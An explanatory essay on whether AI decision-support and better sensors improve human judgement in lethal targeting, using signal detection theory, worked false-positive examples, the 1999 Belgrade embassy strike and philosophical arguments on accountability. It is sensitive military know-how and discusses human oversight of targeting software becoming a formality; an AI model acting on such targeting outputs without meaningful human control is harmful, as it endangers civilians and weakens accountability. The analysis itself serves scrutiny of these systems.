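# Whether better sensing and targeting technology improves human judgement in lethal decisions, and who answers for the errors

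## How a decision to kill is made and where machines enter it

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for American operations that involve several services, defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a suitable response to each. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades and now do much more of it. Software searches images, phone records and intercepted messages for possible targets and recommends some of them to the people who decide.

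Suppose a targeting system marks a building as a weapons store. An officer looks at the evidence on the screen, agrees, and approves an air strike, but the people inside turn out to be a family with no part in the war. Did the officer judge better with the system than without it? And who answers for the deaths: the officer, the analyst who passed the recommendation on, the commander who set the rules, the company that wrote the software, or the state? This is a mistaken strike, meaning an attack that hits people or objects the attackers would not have chosen to hit had they known the facts. Such a strike may or may not be a crime.

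Both questions depend on what the officer decided. That is less than one might think, because other people, and increasingly software, have done most of the work on the file before it arrives.

### The steps of a planned strike

NATO and the United States both organise targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, choice of weapons, approval, execution and assessment of the result. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, describes phases that overlap and run backwards as well as forwards. The account below puts the work in a tidier order than real operations follow.

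A decision to kill starts with collecting data from satellites, drones, phone intercepts, social media and biometric records. People decide what to watch, after political leaders have approved the broad categories of target that the force may attack. Militaries have long collected more data than their analysts can read. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls leaving a great deal of information unused because there were too few analysts.

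Detection means noticing that something is there or has changed. Software can compare each new satellite image with earlier ones and flag the differences. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows an invented strike to show how this might work. Airwars monitors civilian harm and criticises these systems, so the story illustrates a danger but does not measure it. Airwars says the technology in the story is in use today. In the story, algorithms monitoring a town flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, and a human analyst examines it more closely.

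Identification is the step from "trucks" to "enemy trucks". In the Airwars story, a phone enters the area and sends a message. Software intercepts the message and translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Registration records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man. A program that analyses his calls, contacts and movements rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. If the man is a civilian, the rating is a false positive, the term for classifying a civilian or civilian object as a lawful target.

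Planned targeting can be far slower than this. Ekelhof describes analyses of a whole enemy system that take many months, and analysing an oil refinery may require a refinery expert. A separate step, called vetting, then checks whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target performs the function that analysts ascribe to it. She estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of all targeting. Software that changes intelligence work therefore affects most of the targeting process, even if it is not part of a weapon.

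The air, land, sea and special-operations commands next nominate targets for a joint list. Working groups review them several times, and a board of advisers and national representatives discusses the results with the commander. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) includes nomination and prioritisation among the tasks that armed forces can also give to software. Even a non-binding ranking matters, because the commander chooses among the targets that reach the meeting.

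Then comes the check against the law, though in practice staff make parts of it at several points. Three rules of war matter most:

- Distinction allows forces to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected.
- The duty of precautions obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do what is feasible to avoid harming them or at least to reduce the harm. That includes checking the target and choosing a suitable weapon.

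Staff also ask whether a target fits the commander's aims and what would happen if it were left alone. They routinely use software in this step. One program, DCiDE, estimates collateral damage, and another calculates how effective a given weapon would be. The commander receives an estimate of civilian harm, which is not guaranteed to be accurate.

Proportionality and precautions depend on what people expected and what they could have found out. A strike can therefore kill the wrong people and still be lawful. A commander who attacks expecting excessive harm breaks the law even if nobody dies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, says in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that a computer may inform these legal decisions, but a human must make them and remains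 accountable for them.

The commander now approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it until better intelligence comes in. Most people mean this step when they speak of a human decision to kill. The commander relies on briefings and cannot redo the months of analysis behind them.

A unit then plans and carries out the mission. A pilot can still call off an attack after seeing civilians nearby, but is also flying the aircraft into position and watching for missiles. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, expresses doubt that this amounts to meaningful control. The article points out that a Tomahawk cruise missile hits a fixed and well-mapped target from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot does. Accuracy here means reaching the specified coordinates. In May 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb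 struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because faulty maps and a flawed review had produced the wrong coordinates. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away.

The last step is to assess whether the weapon hit, whether it had the effect the commander wanted, and whether the attack was lawful. Images show fairly well whether the weapon hit, and software can help to interpret them, but they are worse at showing who was in the building. Ekelhof notes that establishing civilian harm after an air attack may require people on the ground. If nobody discovers an error, nobody can learn from it or answer for it.

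### Strikes decided in seconds

Many targets come up too late for a board to review. American doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets known in advance, from dynamic targeting, for those that come up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Dynamic targeting follows the same steps, but a few people carry them out quickly, sometimes in a cockpit. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Technology and Society, one controller on the supporting radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was in contact with the fighters had not heard about it. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

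Air defence leaves even less time, because incoming rockets arrive quickly and even a fully attentive operator needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. The Phalanx gun on American warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can therefore search, detect, evaluate, track and fire by themselves. Ekelhof leaves such systems out of her analysis because self-defence bypasses the elaborate targeting process. People exercise judgement over these systems earlier, when they decide which objects the system should treat as threats and when to put it in automatic mode.

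Planned strikes may be moving towards this tempo. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that AI helped American forces send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose reported in 2026. That is about 21 targets an hour, or roughly one every three minutes. This rate does not show how long people had to review each target, because staffs may have prepared many of them long before and several teams can work at once.

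### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The officer's screen is a decision-support system, which is software that gathers and ranks information or recommends targets, leaving a person to approve or reject them. The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives essentially the same definition from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2021) adds that the user of such a weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack.

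A weapon can be unmanned, guided and sophisticated without being autonomous in this sense. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, excludes "fire-and-forget" smart bombs and drones from the category. It even excludes loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a good moment to strike, if a person picked the target beforehand.

People still use the term "autonomous weapon" loosely, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees no agreement on its meaning. Some apparent disputes about facts are therefore disagreements about definitions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to the ICRC, autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield. Bondar and Mande (2026) write in *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a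 drone or other platform. But they mean a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it, which is a much higher bar than selecting and attacking a target.

Bondar and Mande also want the definition to cover software. A program that picked targets and ordered drones to strike them would count as an autonomous weapon even though it ran only on a server. They have a point, because a person's approval is what separates decision support from an autonomous weapon. Software such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System therefore counts as decision support only as long as somebody has to approve what it recommends.

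However, a person can approve a strike without exercising much judgement. The ICRC worries that users of autonomous weapons will be unable to predict or control the effects, and that users of decision-support systems will approve the output without scrutiny. Horowitz calls it a myth that American policy requires a "human in the loop". The Department of Defense asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so how much a person must do depends largely on how "judgment" is interpreted.

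### Four abilities that judgement combines

To judge well, an officer has to see what is there. In the Airwars story, a drone shows four people loading large boxes into trucks at the community centre. Better cameras help most directly with seeing, as does software that picks out objects in more footage than any analyst could watch.

Inferring what it means is harder. The boxes might hold rockets or food, and "launching soon" could refer to a missile or a shop. A sharper picture of a closed box doesn't show what is inside. The answer has to come from other evidence about who these people are and what they are doing, and a bad translation or an innocent phone call to a cousin in the army can make that evidence misleading.

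Suppose the boxes do hold rockets and there are families next door. The officer must weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill and suggest a smaller one. It can't measure whether the harm would be "excessive", because that requires a moral and legal comparison between unlike things.

Finally, the officer needs to know how sure to be. An analyst cannot tell from a score of seven out of ten alone what share of the people who score seven are combatants, so the score may not mean a 70 percent probability. Good judgement here requires calibrated trust, which means relying on a source only as much as its accuracy warrants. People can fail at this through automation bias (relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants) or algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice although it is at least as accurate as the alternative).

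Anyone who says that a system improves judgement should therefore specify which ability it improves. A tool that finds twice as many trucks has helped with seeing, but any claim that it helps with something else needs separate evidence.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can also mean several things. A person is causally responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the deaths, and this is usually true of many people. In the case of the family in the building, they might include an engineer who chose the training data and a technician who failed to update a map. Most of them may have done nothing wrong.

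Moral responsibility is narrower, because it applies only to people it is fair to blame. Whether blame is fair depends on what a person knew, what they could have found out, and how much freedom they had to act differently. An analyst with three minutes and no translator can find out little, and some of the blame may belong to whoever decided that three minutes was enough.

Individual legal responsibility concerns whether a court or a military authority can punish a particular person. That generally depends on the person's state of mind as well as the result, so an honest mistake may not be a crime. A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and may owe reparation for an unlawful strike even when no individual is guilty of an offence.

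The machine bears only causal responsibility. Humans remain legally responsible for decisions about force, as the ICRC insists. This rules out blaming the software but does not establish which human is accountable. Technology and Society calls the line of accountability "quite clear" for mistakes like the one in Belgrade, where people at a high level chose the target. The chain of command may well have been clear, but the same article blames faulty maps and a failed review, and knowing who signed the order does not tell us who was at fault for either. A responsibility gap exists when a wrongful death occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

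Optimists expect that people who see more of the battlefield and have a computed estimate of civilian harm will kill fewer of the wrong people. Even the ICRC accepts that careful use of these systems can support compliance with the law and reduce the risk to civilians.

One worry is that speed and volume turn approval into a formality, leaving the officer to carry the blame for a decision they had no real chance to make. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

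## Why better sensors need not produce better decisions

New drone cameras have a longer range, guided bombs land closer to their aim points, and software can search in minutes an archive that would take an analyst weeks. Optimists about targeting technology usually infer from such improvements that the people who use this equipment will make better decisions about whom to kill.

In that last step, someone may confuse hitting the aim point with choosing the right target, more data with better understanding, speed with quality, or a system's average accuracy with its user's skill. These mistakes are understandable because better equipment often does lead to better decisions, and in each case one can specify when it does.

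### Accurate weapons and wrong targets

The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 went where their crew had aimed them, so more accurate bombs would not have prevented the error. John Hamre (1999), the deputy defense secretary, said "we had the target located in the wrong building". George Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. Intelligence officers wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. They had its street address, but a guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the building. One officer therefore used a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations, and arrived at the embassy. Tenet put the real headquarters about 300 metres away, closer than other accounts do.

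Accuracy matters a great deal when analysts have identified the right target and the danger is to people nearby. A bomb that lands within a few metres of its target is then safer than one that lands within a few hundred, and it can carry a smaller charge. But better guidance cannot correct the error when analysts misidentify the target. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) lists this as one cause of civilian deaths, along with not knowing that civilians are nearby and setting off explosives hidden in the building.

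Amos Fox argues that precise strikes often hit their aim point without achieving their purpose, so armies strike again and end up killing more civilians. He calls this the Precision Paradox. In March and April 2003, American forces aimed precision strikes at 13 senior Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, while more than 100 bystanders died. These strikes show that an accurate weapon is little use if the intended victim is somewhere else, but not that unguided bombs would have killed fewer people. Fox concedes that nobody can rerun a battle such as Mosul with different weapons to find out.

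### More data

Richards Heuer wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) for CIA analysts. One chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?*, questions the assumption that analysts go wrong mainly because they know too little. It describes an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Slovic showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 kinds of facts about a horse and asked each to choose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have. Each handicapper then predicted the results of 40 past races with each set of facts and stated his confidence.

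Their average accuracy stayed the same however much information they had. Three of the eight did worse with more information, two did better and three did not change, but all became steadily more confident. The Australian think tank ASPI puts their accuracy at between 15 and 20 percent. Their confidence roughly matched this when they had five facts but was much too high when they had 40.

The study had only eight participants, and it tested judgements about horses rather than military targets. But 32 clinical psychologists who read a case file in four instalments showed the same pattern, becoming much more confident but hardly more accurate. Heuer warns against taking such findings at face value, because extra information sometimes does help.

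Heuer's explanation of when more information helps is more useful than the experiments. In some work, such as judging whether an army division is ready for combat, analysts agree on how to interpret the evidence, so better data gives a better answer. In other work, the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions about how people behave and what is normal in a place. Analysts doing this work "typically form a picture first and then select the pieces to fit". Counting tanks in a depot is much like judging combat readiness. Deciding whether four people loading boxes are a rocket crew depends much more on assumptions, and an extra hour of video may only give analysts more evidence that fits the picture they already have.

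The kind of data matters too. As Voss points out, images do not show why something moved, and a drone's video can miss what is outside the frame. An intercepted call reveals at best what the speaker believes. A sharper camera solves none of these problems, but a different kind of sensor may solve one. For example, if a blurry picture might show a military radar, an analyst can ask for a recording of the radio emissions from the same spot. New data improves a decision when it helps rule out an explanation that was still plausible.

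### Speed

American officials have tended to promise that AI will make decisions both faster and better. In a Department of Defense article from November 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, said that AI could speed up commanders' decisions and improve their "quality and accuracy". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* reports that the Pentagon promised "better decisions faster" in its strategy that year.

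By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards speed. "Speed wins; speed dominates", said Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He wanted the speed of AI deployment to become the new benchmark for the department's programs. The department's AI strategy (2026) ranks a group of projects "by speed and impact". In a memo to commanders quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

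These statements are about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast an officer approves a strike. Still, nobody can tell from deployment speed whether anyone's decisions have improved. Hegseth also described barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", although testing is one of the few ways to learn a system's error rates before people use it in a war.

Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns against confusing military advantage with better decisions. She too expects speed to turn approval into a formality, but she offers no measurements of this effect.

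Speed improves decisions when evidence goes out of date. A photograph of a truck is less useful an hour later, and a slow staff may bomb a place the truck has left. Speed can also help if people spend the time it saves on checking. Suppose software cuts the preparation of a target file from sixty minutes to ten. The analyst could use the other fifty minutes to look for evidence that the target is a civilian, or could prepare five more files without giving any target more scrutiny.

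### Sensitivity and threshold

Testing whether an accurate system makes its user accurate requires a measure that works for both people and machines. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s, provides one. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) mentions its use in studies of military radar, medical diagnosis, child welfare decisions and policing.

Suppose an observer scores each person in a town on how much they look like a combatant. Combatants score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap, since some civilians carry long objects and some fighters do nothing suspicious all day. The observer flags everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. The hit rate, h, is the share of combatants flagged, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of civilians flagged.

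Two separate things determine these rates. One is sensitivity, or how well the observer can tell the groups apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An observer who guesses at random has a d′ of zero.

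The decision threshold is the amount of evidence an observer requires before calling something a target. Lowering it catches more combatants but also flags more civilians. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to an AI model that assesses damaged buildings, notes that hits and false alarms both rise even though the underlying evidence hasn't changed. Better sensors can increase sensitivity, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

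Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best choice. Let b be the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everyone examined. The observer should flag a person only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a combatant as from a civilian, where

β = ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

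If one person in twenty is a combatant and wrongly flagging a civilian is as bad as missing a combatant, β is 19. If it is ten times as bad, β is 190. No sensor can determine how much worse one error is than the other, because that depends on how much someone thinks a civilian's safety is worth.

The bell curves are a simplification. *Fairness On The Ground* notes, for example, that the theory misestimates the threshold when the evidence falls into three separate clumps. Even then, telling things apart is still different from deciding how much evidence to require.

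### A worked example

In an invented example, a force examines 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants and 950 are civilians. A human observer with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 flags 40 combatants and 95 civilians. The force then buys a better system, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. It flags 45 combatants and, on average, 47.5 civilians.

The new system is better in every respect. It finds more combatants and halves the number of civilians under suspicion. Yet about half of the people it flags are still civilians. The share of flagged people who are lawful targets is

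hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Of the people flagged, 30 percent are combatants when the observer does the flagging and 49 percent when the system does. Even the system's low false-positive rate of 5 percent produces many errors because it applies to 950 civilians, while the hit rate of 90 percent applies to only 50 combatants. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap.

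The same system can do well in a trial and badly in a town. Suppose the manufacturer tests it on 500 combatants and 500 civilians, and it flags 450 of the combatants and 25 of the civilians, so 95 percent of its flags are correct. When the force moves the unchanged system to the town, that figure falls to 49 percent because combatants make up a much smaller share of the people there.

The threshold can matter as much as the sensor. The table below shows the effect of changing the new system's threshold while keeping its sensitivity the same, assuming bell-curve distributions.

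| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| New system | 0.90 | 0.05 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| New system, lower threshold | 0.95 | 0.10 | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| New system, higher threshold | 0.73 | 0.01 | 36 | 9.5 | 79% |

A commander who is impressed by the new system may decide that it is safe to act on weaker evidence. If the commander lowers the threshold until the system catches 95 percent of combatants, it flags two or three more combatants and another 47.5 civilians. That brings the number of civilians flagged back to 95, the same as with the old observer, so civilians are no safer even though the equipment is much better.

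An operator can reasonably demand less extra evidence after a reliable machine has flagged someone, because the flag is itself evidence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, show that a rational operator would do this, and would demand more evidence when the machine classifies someone as a non-target. Operators err when they relax the standard further than the machine's record justifies, or relax it for the whole operation because the equipment seems good. People also tend to adjust too little when circumstances change. Meyer and Kuchar describe many experiments, including some on military target detection, in which people did not move their thresholds far enough when targets became rarer or errors had worse consequences. An operator who learned the job where combatants were common may therefore flag far too many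 people where combatants are rare.

A threshold also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Under the new system's original setting, a person who just clears the threshold has about an 8 percent chance of being a combatant. Flagging that person makes sense only if missing a combatant is about eleven times as bad as flagging a civilian. That weighting is very hard to defend if a flag leads to a bombing, though it may be sensible if a flag leads to a closer look.

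### Ten times as many people

Running software on more people takes little extra work, so the force might now examine 10,000 people instead of 1,000. With the same base rate, the new system flags 450 combatants and 475 civilians. That is five times as many civilians as the human observer flagged, although the system's false-positive rate is half the observer's.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what the force does with the extra capacity. If it stops after identifying 40 combatants, the new system produces about 42 false flags, compared with the observer's 95. If it pursues everyone on the longer list, the new system puts more civilians in danger even though it is more accurate.

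The share of combatants may also fall as the search widens, since forces presumably look first where they expect to find them. If the 10,000 people include only 100 combatants, the system flags 90 of them and 495 civilians, so only 15 percent of its flags are correct. More of its flags are correct where combatants are common. In a trench that civilians left months ago, nearly everyone the system flags will be a combatant.

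### What a human reviewer adds

An operator need not attack everyone the system flags. Suppose a reviewer independently judges each person the new system flagged among the original 1,000 and catches 90 percent of the false flags. About 5 of the 47.5 civilians would remain on the list. The reviewer would also reject some real combatants, which this calculation leaves out.

Suppose that the reviewer follows the machine two times in three and judges independently the rest of the time. About 32 civilians stay on the list because the reviewer never really considered them, and the reviewer misses between one and two more when judging independently, for a total of about 33. The reviewer is as skilled as before and still signs every decision, but catches 30 percent of the errors instead of 90. The two-in-three figure is invented, and only experiments can show how often real reviewers follow a machine.

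Meyer and Kuchar calculate how well a person and a machine can perform together under ideal conditions. If each has a sensitivity of 1 and they use different evidence, their best combined sensitivity is about 1.3. It would be about 1.4 if the machine passed on everything it had measured instead of only a yes or a no. A machine with a sensitivity of 2 and a person with a sensitivity of 1 reach about 2.06 together, so the person adds almost nothing. These results assume that the person gives the machine exactly the right weight. Someone who trusts a weak machine too much can do worse than they would have done alone, and distrusting a very good machine can make the combined result worse than the machine's own.

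Using a system doesn't automatically make a person as accurate as the system is on average. A person and a system together do clearly better than either alone when they have similar ability, they draw on different evidence, and the person's trust matches the system's reliability.

Douer and Meyer apply the same theory to a weapon that needs an operator's approval. They measure how much uncertainty remains about whether the weapon will attack an object once the machine's classification of it is known, and attribute that uncertainty to the human. In their numerical example, the human share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive, even though the operator always makes the final decision. This shows that a person who makes the final decision may have very little effect on the result.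 Because the Douer and Meyer measure is of average causal influence, it does not settle how much blame anyone deserves.

### Reviewers who share the machine's errors

The calculation that left 5 civilians assumed that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the machine's, which is often false. In the Airwars story, software translated a message as "launching soon". If the translation is wrong, a reviewer who reads it will make the same mistake as the machine.

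Suppose that 30 of the 47.5 false flags come from errors in phone records, and that the reviewer has to rely on the same records. A diligent reviewer who catches 90 percent of the other false flags still leaves about 32 civilians on the list, almost the same number as a deferential reviewer who follows the machine two times in three. Training people to be more sceptical would help the deferential reviewer far more than the diligent one, who needs another source of information.

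*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of why independent evidence matters. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. If both do so on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1 percent. But if the second flag just repeats the first, the chance is still 6.5 percent, and a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will overestimate it as 83.1 percent.

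Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and model when it makes assistance harmful. In their model, the benefit of a machine equals the value of the new information it provides minus the damage done by misusing it. When a person already knows most of the machine's evidence, they learn little and double count a lot, so they do worse with the machine than alone. Improving the machine doesn't necessarily help, because it may only become better at summarising what the person already knew. This is one reason scores from testing the machine alone can mislead buyers.

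The model also supports the case for better sensors. A new kind of sensor can provide evidence that the person did not have, so even someone who combines the two sources naively may benefit. The model gives less support to the view that human review is an automatic safeguard, because if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the machine alone eventually makes smaller errors than the assisted person.

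The reviewers of the Belgrade target had the same problem, though no AI was involved. According to Tenet, three meetings at the CIA reviewed the target, but no one questioned how the officer had located it, and the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff then checked the coordinates against what an analyst had entered in a database, which Tenet called a "circular process". The databases also placed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away, so a search for sensitive buildings nearby found nothing.

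American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody consulted them. An intelligence officer with no part in the operation and a different source of information came closer to preventing the strike than several layers of review did. He remembered that the headquarters was a block away from the chosen spot, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. He called again on the day, when the aircraft were already on their way, but the people he spoke to apparently understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

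A reviewer who sees the same data as the machine can still catch some of its errors. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human watches the video, sees no weapon and goes no further. The reviewer can catch this error because the machine misread good footage. A reviewer who saw only the machine's score would have no basis for disagreeing with it. And if the footage were clear but showed the wrong house, watching it more carefully would not help.

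### Fatigue, fear and inconsistency

Human observers are not a very high standard to beat. They get tired and distracted, and two of them may judge the same video differently. In signal detection theory, this inconsistency adds noise to the scores and lowers sensitivity. Fear can also lower the threshold, so that a soldier who expects an ambush more readily mistakes a harmless object for a weapon. Software can apply the same threshold at any hour, and it does not fear for its life.

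This is a good reply to anyone who compares a machine with an ideal human. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the former Navy pilot calls people "very much error prone" in real conditions and argues that forces would be obliged to use autonomous targeting if someone could show it was superior, which the pilot considers "a very high bar". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has also made a case for machines based on human failings.

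The drawback of consistency is that a system repeats its mistakes. Ten analysts studying a farmer's routine may make different mistakes, and one of them may read it correctly. A program that misreads the routine will make the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it until somebody notices. One correction can then fix every copy, whereas analysts would have to be corrected individually.

Software does not remove the influence of mood on thresholds either, because people still choose the cut-off and may be afraid when they do. *FearCaut-Qwen* reports that researchers could also shift an AI model's own criterion by steering it with emotional states. These problems concern only classification, and Wood and Rebera argue that a system may correctly identify a combatant and still miss a reason not to attack.

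### What theory leaves open

Signal detection theory can show how an excellent sensor might lead to more mistaken strikes or to far fewer. The outcome depends on numbers the theory cannot provide, including the hit and false-positive rates of the person and machine working together in wartime, the proportion of valid targets among the people they examine, and the threshold commanders actually apply. It also depends on how often reviewers follow the machine, how many errors they share with it, and whether the force uses a faster system to check more carefully or to attack more targets.

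Experiments can estimate how often reviewers follow a machine. The false-positive rate and the base rate are harder to estimate, because somebody has to find out who the flagged people really were, including those the force has killed. Heuer observed that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback on their judgements. If a force records every dead man as a combatant, its false-positive rate will appear to be zero.

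## Moral arguments about machine error and responsibility

A force that counts its false positives honestly must still decide how many to accept. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that number should be lower for a machine than for a soldier, and about whether anyone can fairly answer for the errors that remain. Most write about autonomous weapons, and some of their arguments change when a person approves each strike.

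### Better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, asks only that machines do better than soldiers. He doesn't expect a robot to behave perfectly in war, but thinks an imperfect one could still save civilians.

Arkin's best reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, and if the man does have a grenade, the army loses a machine. In signal detection terms, the robot can use a higher decision threshold, which protects civilians even if its sensors are no better than the soldier's eyes. A remotely piloted drone has the same advantage, though, so this argument for keeping soldiers out of danger does not necessarily justify removing humans from the decision.

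Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine more sources of information, and to be free of anger and of the tendency to bend new evidence to fit existing beliefs. They might also report crimes by the soldiers beside them. To show how much room there is for improvement, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's office on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged property. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

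These figures are good evidence that soldiers abuse civilians, but they provide little evidence of how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters and none of how often machines do. Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that engineers had yet to solve.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics tend to compare the machine with a person who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on their decisions. Heller replies that psychologists have spent decades showing that no such person exists, least of all in combat.

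That is a fair complaint, but it applies to both sides. Heller compares psychologists' findings about people with his own expectations of future machines. He predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers. A fair comparison would use evidence about existing machines as well as people, including the errors machines make outside the laboratory.

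Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, rejects comparing humans against autonomous weapons, because armed forces mostly use people and machines together. Workers label the data, engineers choose which features the software looks for, and its output influences what an analyst notices and which targets a commander considers. When such a team kills the wrong person, it is often impossible to say whether the error was human or mechanical. Bo adds that states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unacceptable, and that there are hardly any statistics on human targeting errors to compare a machine with.

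Bo is right about the unit, but one can still ask whether a force that uses the software kills fewer of the wrong people than the same force without it. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask roughly this question. They compare a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human force with the same civilian's risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. They would permit the weapons only if the second risk is lower than the first and as low as technology allows. The missing statistics that Bo complains about are then a practical obstacle, because hardly anyone knows the risk from an all-human force.

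### Should the machine's limit be lower?

A serious argument can be made against requiring more of machines than that they wrongly kill fewer civilians than soldiers do (r2 < r1). Suppose that soldiers in a war would wrongly kill 100 civilians a year and that machines doing the same work would kill 50. A rule that bans the machines until they would kill only 10 would lead to 50 more deaths for every year of waiting. It makes no difference to the victims what kind of error killed them. Anyone who wants a stricter limit for machines therefore needs either a reason strong enough to justify those deaths or a reason to doubt the figure of 50.

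Simpson and Müller demand that the risk a machine poses be as low as technology allows. A manufacturer can often reduce that risk by improving a sensor or raising a threshold, while nobody can redesign a frightened young soldier. If a machine that kills 30 people is available at a reasonable cost, a force that fields one that kills 50 has chosen to let 20 more people die. The demand doesn't require anyone to wait for a machine that nobody can yet build, so it avoids most of the harm of delay. It also applies to the equipment that armies give their soldiers, and in that sense it is not a special rule for machines.

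People forgive some of a soldier's mistakes because the soldier could have died by hesitating. Arkin's robot has no life to lose, so its makers cannot use that excuse, and the limit on acceptable errors should fall by the share of human errors that comes from self-protection. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent cannot use that excuse either.

The number of errors grows with the number of people examined. In the earlier example, software with half the observer's false-positive rate still flagged five times as many civilians, because it examined ten times as many people. If all 10,000 of those people live in one town, a civilian's chance of being flagged has risen from 1 percent to 5 percent.

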